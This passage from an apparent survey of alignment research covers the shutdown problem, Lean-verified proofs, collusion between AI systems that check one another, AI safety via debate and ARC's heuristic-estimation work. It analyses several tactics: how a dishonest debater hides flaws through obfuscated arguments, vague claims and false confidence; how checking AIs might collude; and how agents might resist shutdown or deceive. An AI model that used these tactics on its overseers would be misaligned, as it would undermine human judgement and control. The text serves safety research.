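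Thorstad makes a similar objection to a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to teach an agent any reward function that does well on the training examples. They take a function that favours shutdown in some new situation and swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such states, far more functions favour staying on than shutting down. Thorstad rejects the assumption, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to related theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues on the grounds that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about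 how that agent will behave.

Thornley's proposed solution has drawbacks too. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in a small simulated grid to be equally likely to choose a short or a long life, and to collect as many coins as possible in either. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or press a button that extends its life to five steps and collect 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 100. Both get the maximum score on the paper's measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent only with others that live equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

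A reader of Thornley's online essay, also called *The shutdown problem*, raised another difficulty. An agent might deceive people because deception helps it with its task, and avoid shutdown only as a side effect. Removing its preference for a longer life would not remove that reason to deceive.

### What a proof checker can and cannot find

Proofs about shutdown are long enough that a reader can overlook a mistake. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean would reject a proof that confused the average of max(U, 0) with the larger of the average and 0. One team proved a theorem about debate between AI systems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and also formalised it in Lean. The team advises readers who are unsure about the paper's constants to trust the formal version.

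A proof checked in Lean can still rest on an assumption that is false of real systems. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, gives a complete machine-checked proof of every result. But where a result depends on a statistical claim, the formal version includes that claim as a hypothesis. The proof shows that the result follows if the claim holds, and researchers have to find out in some other way whether it does.

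Lean also cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines "the robot defers" as "the robot sends a message before acting". Lean would accept a proof that the robot always defers, even if the robot never waited for an answer. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that starts from a theorem and finds every definition that could change its meaning. It leaves out anything that only the proof uses, because Lean has already checked the proof. People still have to read the remaining definitions, but there are far fewer of them than lines of proof.

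These limits matter for *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a foundation for AI alignment. This theorem from economics shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules behaves as if they were maximising the average of some numerical score. The formal proof removes any doubt that this conclusion follows from the rules, but it doesn't show that AI systems or people obey them. Thornley's proposal depends on building agents that break one of these rules.

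A more substantial example is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, in which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that can read each other's code. Their concern is that AI systems that developers use to check one another might collude instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

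Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The proof system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. DupocBot needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Without the proof, a breaker relying on intuition would have expected both copies to defect and wrongly rejected a design like this.

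Duclaux and colleagues checked the theory in Lean and settled the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets a rival program, CupodBot. Some other outcomes depend on an unanswered question about how long certain proofs must be. For these, as they acknowledge, they proved only that the outcome follows from a particular answer. They also assume that the proof system never proves anything false. Nobody yet has a practical figure for how long DupocBot's search must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests measuring it for small programs first.

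### AI-written proofs

Formal proofs used to take so much work that theorists rarely attempted them while a scheme was still changing. AI has since reduced that work. By March 2026, a mathematician working with AI agents had produced a complete formal proof of a theorem from plasma physics in ten days, in a project listed on Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages. The proof runs to 10,445 lines and took 229 prompts from the mathematician and more than 27,000 AI turns. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation between pairs of programs.

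Ten days is still longer than the day or two that Mark Xu allows for finding a counterexample, but a person no longer has to do most of the work. An alignment theorist can now reasonably ask for a formal proof of a scheme, weaken one assumption, and ask again. Each failed proof attempt might reveal a case like the toddler in the car.

People are still needed mostly to choose the assumptions and read the definitions. *Lean Atlas* warns that AI provers may widen the gap between what the checker accepts and what people meant, especially in fields whose definitions are unfamiliar to experts in formal proof. Alignment is such a field, and its researchers still disagree about what "deferring" or "manipulating" should mean. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that checked proofs could serve as rewards for training future AI provers. If a prover trained this way could also choose its own definitions,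 training would reward it for proving an easier theorem than the one people wanted.

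## One proposal through every kind of check: AI safety via debate

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Two AIs argue in front of a human judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Researchers have looked for counterexamples to debate, proved theorems about it, checked one of the proofs in Lean, and run experiments with people and with AI models. We can therefore compare what each kind of check finds in the same idea.

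### The 2018 proposal and its theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. The judge then decides which AI said the most useful true things, and one AI wins exactly what the other loses.

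The judge hears only one line of argument, not everything relevant to the choice. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two professionals play Go. The novice cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting, but they supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. In the theorem, a program H takes the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

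Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI proposes solutions and the judge checks them, the judge can handle NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku that are easy to check but may be hard to solve. Each further round of argument and reply extends the range. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

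The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. The answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can make a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob's reply x₁, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

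1. Alice says there are 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the 3.
2. Alice says there is 1 from 8 to 11 and there are 2 from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the 2.
3. Alice says there is 1 among 12 and 13 and 1 among 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair.
4. Alice says 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion numbers. But Bob has to know at every step which half contains the lie. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge follows the program without mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

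### What the proposers found themselves

Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate might fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a judge might never give up a false belief. Alice might also be too strong for Bob to refute.

They also found a clear counterexample. Debate can check a long simulation by having Alice give the state halfway through and Bob say which half is wrong, repeating until they disagree about a single step. But if every step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise. For example, she could claim 1,000 fair coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob cannot win by challenging any of them. Here he could point to the total, but Irving and colleagues did not think such an obvious sign always exists, and left the problem open.

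Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. If the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, this fell to 74.4%. In informal games between people about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, they found lying extremely difficult.

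In both games the honest player could see the whole image, so neither game could show what happens when the honest player knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

### Debates between people

In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano report testing debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The debaters argued over physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

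The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful judges who could not solve the problems on their own. A separate person, who did not see the debate, settled disputes about what a question meant.

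The dishonest debaters found ways to win that the theorem had not ruled out in practice, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The liar avoids precise answers and steers away from weak points | Each side states explicit claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
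| The liar makes a vague statement and later picks a convenient meaning | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made |
| The liar asks the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs some of the score |
| The liar exaggerates how certain something is | The score depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |

The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. The experiments used human debaters, who cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

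A numerical example illustrates the last change. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards the better prediction, the liar wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the liar gains 0.03 bits relative to the honest debater when the statement is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false, so the honest debater scores about 0.12 bits higher on average.

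Each of these changes came from a round of the builder-breaker game in which the breaker had to make the trick work on a real judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a flaw without either debater knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they did not find a rule that stopped it.

Their example from formal logic shows how to build such an argument. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, where neither she nor Bob can tell which, and argues:

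- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Bob can be sure of this without knowing which step to challenge. Alice can then split each step into two in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. This gives four steps, again with exactly one wrong. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are correct.

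If Bob guesses at every split, he reaches the wrong step in about 1 in 1,000 debates. A judge who checks 50 randomly chosen final steps has about a 5% chance of finding it. Training would therefore reward Alice for the lie almost every time.

The judge cannot solve this by trusting Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument from Alice with 1,024 correct steps. In both cases, the judge would see a long argument in which the steps they check are correct. Rejecting all such arguments would cause false alarms, and accepting them all would cause misses.

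Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. But the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, so the evidence that these were hard to refute came mainly from the people who wrote them.

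Geoffrey Irving and others had reasoned years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. The experiments showed that this general problem mattered, because people could often exploit it in ordinary language, in a way that was hard to tell from honest argument.

The theorem had not exposed the problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can work out whether A is true and go straight to the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano had strengthened the theorem by showing that debate with cross-examination could handle NEXP, a larger class than PSPACE, but this too assumed unlimited computing power. They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. These are roughly the answers that someone could support with a full written proof of manageable length, which a judge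 could check with the help of random sampling.

They also concluded that a judge can trust a long argument if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or so robust that it could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gave the first repair with a proof. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. In the example, Bob would check all 1,024 steps himself and point the judge to the wrong one. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can do their jobs with limited computation.

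In the theorem, debate is a game in which each player's payoff is their probability of winning. For each question, the player with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that wins with high probability, even against an opponent who uses far more computation. The paper also covers computations with random steps, a case that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

Under the theorem, the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, but debate loses its main attraction. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, which are easy to write out, but 30 rounds would produce about a billion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

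DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023) contains the Lean version. It defines the protocol and the honest players, proves that the right side wins, and counts how many questions each player asks the judge. It also includes a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the outcome can change when the judge's answers change slightly. Irving (2023) announced it on a forum for Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling it a fairly simple theorem and "just a baby step". The proof does not show whether real arguments are short enough to write out.

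### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting arguments into parts but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities that the subclaims are true instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge decides the final subclaim.

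Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Alice cannot locate the false subclaim either, so she cannot expect to gain by challenging Bob's estimates, and Bob can say that her main claim is false.

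The theorem has two parts, for an argument with d levels of subclaims and a number ρ that limits how fragile the argument may be:

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover can answer every subquestion and each step of the argument is stable enough, then on nearly every question the prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **A dishonest prover cannot do as well.** For any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation.

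With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 (about 0.0039) per debate, while a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. Developers could therefore tell from the payoff whether training had worked.

The estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the effort is "comparable" only when Alice divides each claim into very few parts.

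### What stability means

A step in an argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. More exactly, suppose random errors make each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε. The step is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
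|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| A chain of 1,024 steps, all of which must be right | 1 | 1,024 |

Suppose Alice, an honest prover, uses the 1,024-step chain. Bob, a dishonest estimator, can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right. Alice then gains less than 0.001 by showing that any one step is right, which may be less than Bob gains by denying a true claim.

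The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these false alarms are safer than misses, since a dishonest prover still cannot win. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, and the researchers suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

The original theorem, in the June 2025 preprint, contained an error. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others, instead of each subclaim's separate probability of being wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the corrected paper, dated July 2026. The acknowledgements also thank Lean, but for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof rather than for finding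 this error.

### A challenge to the stability assumption

The preprint proposed making arguments stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes what happens if the evidence is not independent. Suppose Alice offers nine sources, each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority are wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty dataset, they are all wrong together 10% of the time, so nine sources are no better than one. Checking the sources separately gives the same 10% error rate in both cases.

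A weak correlation between sources' errors also limits the value of extra evidence. If the correlation is 0.01, no number of sources can be worth more than about 100 independent ones.

The note's author, who does not work on debate, does not claim that the theorem is false and asked others to check the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already said that a judge cannot verify independence. The corrected definition of stability allows errors to happen together in any pattern, so shared errors are not a counterexample to the corrected theorem. But they remain a problem for a developer who wants to know how often a stable argument is right, because adding sources may not make the argument more reliable.

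### New theory in 2026

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the conclusion uses each one, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

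If Alice falsely claims that a majority of the 99 papers agree, and says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, and at least a quarter of the time it will be one she is wrong about. With three levels of such claims, he catches her in at least 1 debate in 64, so about 190 repeated debates give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean going through 99³, or 970,299, claims.

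In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 theorem's guarantee holds only on average over questions, and its estimator has to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect the new protocol to be easier to train.

They also proved that, within this model, no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. Finding a flaw takes about ρ^d judgements, which is about the number of steps in a chain where every step has to be right. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion informally in 2020, when they said that only small or robust arguments could be trusted.

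*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions the need for a second AI. Debate assumes that the two AIs have equal ability and that one of them tells the truth, which may not be realistic. The paper shows that a single AI can prove its answer to a person if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. In its most efficient protocol, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction that can be wrong without changing the answer. This condition is a special case of the sensitivity limit used by Li and colleagues, so arguments still need to be robust even without an opponent.

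*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people may come as much from facts it has learned as from faster computation, so a theory of debate should put learning at its centre. Barnes and Christiano were similarly concerned that a physicist who has seen hundreds of problems may know that an approach is wrong, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

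### New experiments

Some experimental evidence now bears on the 2018 worry that judges might never give up a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before each debate to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges corrected their mistakes, and those who began with less confidence benefited more. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable.

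Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves. This matters because Irving and colleagues had suggested saving human time by training AI models to predict human verdicts, so that most debates would need no human judge. A developer would have to show that such a model changes its verdict when a person would.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, training language models on reasoning tasks over long texts with verifiable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still found that the incentives went wrong in practice. The theorem describes an ideal estimator and does not show that ordinary training will produce one.

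The table below compares the checks. The times are intervals between publications, not hours of work.

| Check | What it caught | What it missed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers' search for failures | Noisy simulations and possible judge bias | How easily a debater could hide a flaw | Published with the proposal in 2018 |
| PSPACE theorem | No flaw, but it showed what ideal debaters could do | Failures of debaters with limited computing power | Published with the proposal |
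| Digit and photograph games | A liar does better without committing to a claim | Flaws that the honest side cannot locate | Published with the proposal |
| Debates between people | Evasion, ambiguity, false confidence and obfuscated arguments | Whether trained AIs would use the same tricks | About two and a half years after the proposal |
| Doubly-efficient debate and its Lean proof | No flaw, but it removed the need for an all-powerful honest debater | Arguments too long to write out | Three years after the human debates |
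| Prover-estimator proof | Fragile arguments need separate treatment | An error in its own definition of stability | Four and a half years after the human debates, and another year to correct |
| Lower bound for black-box judges | Better rules alone cannot rescue fragile arguments | Knowledge that an AI gains by learning | Nearly six years after the human debates |
| Training language models to debate | Incentives that went wrong despite matching the theory | Questions whose answers nobody can verify | After the 2025 protocol |

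## Turning failure stories into conjectures that can be refuted

In 2021, Christiano forecast a 25 to 50% chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story and a 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year. These forecasts are hard to score because whether a strategy has a known failure story depends on who has looked for one, and ARC's members had to judge for themselves what counted as major progress. By the end of 2022, they still had no worst-case solution to ELK. They then gradually rebuilt their research around mathematical claims that an outsider could, at least in principle, disprove.

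### Estimates that a later argument can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, studied a kind of reasoning that falls short of proof but still gives an answer. Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. Nobody had proved how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events are unrelated, it should happen for about one x in 85. They call this default the presumption of independence:

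P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

A later argument can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The default estimate that x and x + 1 are both prime is also one in 85, but one of them is always even, so the correct probability is zero when x is above 2.

Even a very confident estimate can be wrong. The default reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. But closer analysis shows that any large solution would imply a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the probability drops to 0. The original estimate accounted for chance but not for this unnoticed connection between solutions.

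Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, including that its estimates add up correctly, that it respects proofs, and that repeating an argument changes nothing. They knew of no estimator with all six.

Proposed estimators are much easier to refute than training strategies. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be two complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. If nobody can prove anything more about A and B, the estimator returns ½ for each product, for a total of 2. Nobody has to judge whether this counterexample is plausible. Christiano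 and colleagues similarly rejected their own best candidate because it often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They accepted that even an ideal estimator could be misled. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator could usually succeed.

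ARC hoped to apply such arguments to problems like the SmartVault. If researchers could explain why the camera usually shows a diamond, they could raise an alarm whenever it showed one for a different reason. Mark Xu discussed this plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, with Filan (2023). The hope was that strange events inside a network would help expose an AI that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave.

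### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements they cannot prove, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. Mathematicians know of no reason for any digit to be more common, and without one an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence.

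In 2023, ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are computations whose input can be recovered from the output. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, about one in 1,024 of their outputs, or about 1,000 in total, will also end in ten zeros. The chance that none will is then less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

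Under the conjecture, any circuit with no such cases has a short explanation that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast checking program V that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, and:

- for every circuit with no such cases, some advice makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The condition on random circuits prevents V from simply accepting everything.

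To refute the conjecture, a critic would have to show that every fast checker breaks one of these conditions. Eric Neyman of ARC pointed out that the critic could do this without producing a particular unexplained circuit, by showing that every checker must miss one. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, said that ARC would also have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits commonly had no such cases, because their absence would then not be a coincidence.

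A full refutation would still be extremely difficult. If every true statement of the form "no input does this" had a short proof, V could check the proof. A critic would therefore have to show that some of these true statements have no short proof, which would also prove that P ≠ NP.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so disproving one of those would also count against the original. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version about random neural networks, which they consider closer to what matters in practice. They take no position on whether it is true. ARC's belief in its overall plan rests partly on the original conjecture, but when it published *A computational no-coincidence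 principle*, it had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC chose a goal it could test more directly, predicting a network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs would. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total.

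ARC's matching sampling principle is that every kind of network has an estimator that can do this sort of thing. The estimator receives the network's weights and a short explanation of its structure. For any number of samples N, it should:

1. take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N random inputs;
2. have a mean squared error no larger than that of averaging those N outputs;
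3. be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

ARC found a counterexample to the first version of its conjecture. The explanation could state the right answer, and the estimator could copy it. In the corrected version, the estimator has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and the explanation is too short to list every answer in advance.

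Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC gives the example of a program that returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would suggest an average output of 1, but suppose the only available structural argument suggests 0. If there are about a million possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator should answer roughly 0.0001, because the samples cover only 100 of them.

The missing definition is a serious weakness. Without the third requirement, the principle is trivially true because sampling matches itself, so a critic would have to agree with ARC about what counts as mechanistic before refuting it. ARC says its opinions on this are strong enough to guide research. Individual cases are easier to test, because anyone can run an algorithm on a particular kind of network and compare its error with sampling's.

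### Predicting a random network without running it

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, then applies a function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm is given an MLP with random weights, which it can read, and must estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

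For a single unit, the average output can be calculated exactly. Suppose a unit computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 inputs to get within about 0.01 of this.

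Later layers are harder because ReLU's outputs no longer follow a bell curve. The algorithm summarises them with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with the known cumulants of the input.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it uses an exact rule to calculate the new cumulants.
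3. At each ReLU, it approximates the new cumulants with a series and drops the later terms.
4. After the last layer, it reports the estimated means.

The researchers choose K, the highest order that the algorithm tracks. A higher K requires more computation but makes the error shrink faster as the network gets wider.

Mathematical analysis revealed a flaw in the simplest version. In a network 256 units wide, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/16. Its square is about 0.004, so dropping the later terms causes little error. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, and neither does the error from dropping terms that involve it. Wu and colleagues therefore handled these cases separately. When they removed this correction and a related one in experiments, the error stopped falling with width, as the analysis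 implied it would.

They proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error ε, the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial functions rather than ReLU, so they also measured ReLU networks 256 units wide, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling at equal cost |
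|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

The comparison with sampling is based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer because ARC has not optimised the code.

The advantage grows for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 inputs. A sample of 5,695 inputs would have about a 1% chance of containing such an event.

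ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so ARC hopes to begin with estimates for the random network and update them after each step of training. The present algorithm does not do this, and it would ignore some high-order cumulants that training can make important.

### A contest scored by measurement

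In 2026 ARC and the contest host AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants write algorithms to estimate the average outputs of random networks. ARC had judged the ELK contest itself, but here a program calculates the main score, for which AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the formula:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used / budget)

Lower is better. An entry that uses half its budget has its error halved, but using less than a tenth of it reduces the error no further. If an entry exceeds the budget, the program replaces its predictions with zeros.

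Contestants could use any method. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but the first scored round did not support this. On networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A survey posted on the contest forum, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists cumulant methods as "closed as a competitor".

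For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n is 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so with K = 3 the conjectured bound is 512 times lower in Phase 2.

A sceptic could fairly call this moving the goalposts. The Phase 1 results do not refute the matching sampling principle, because someone may still find a better mechanistic algorithm for deep networks. But they are evidence against ARC's expectation, and the contest produced them within months. The ELK contest could not have given such a clear result against ARC's own approach.

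ARC warned that contestants could cheat the program that counts operations, for instance by changing numbers in its memory. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed to an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that someone had tuned it to the public networks. Phase 2 banned computation that the counter does not track, and people review entries that automatic checks cannot clear.

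ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) still rely partly on judgement, setting aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding. An algorithm can get the top score through careful tuning without adding much to anyone's understanding of networks.

### Faster progress, further from the safety question

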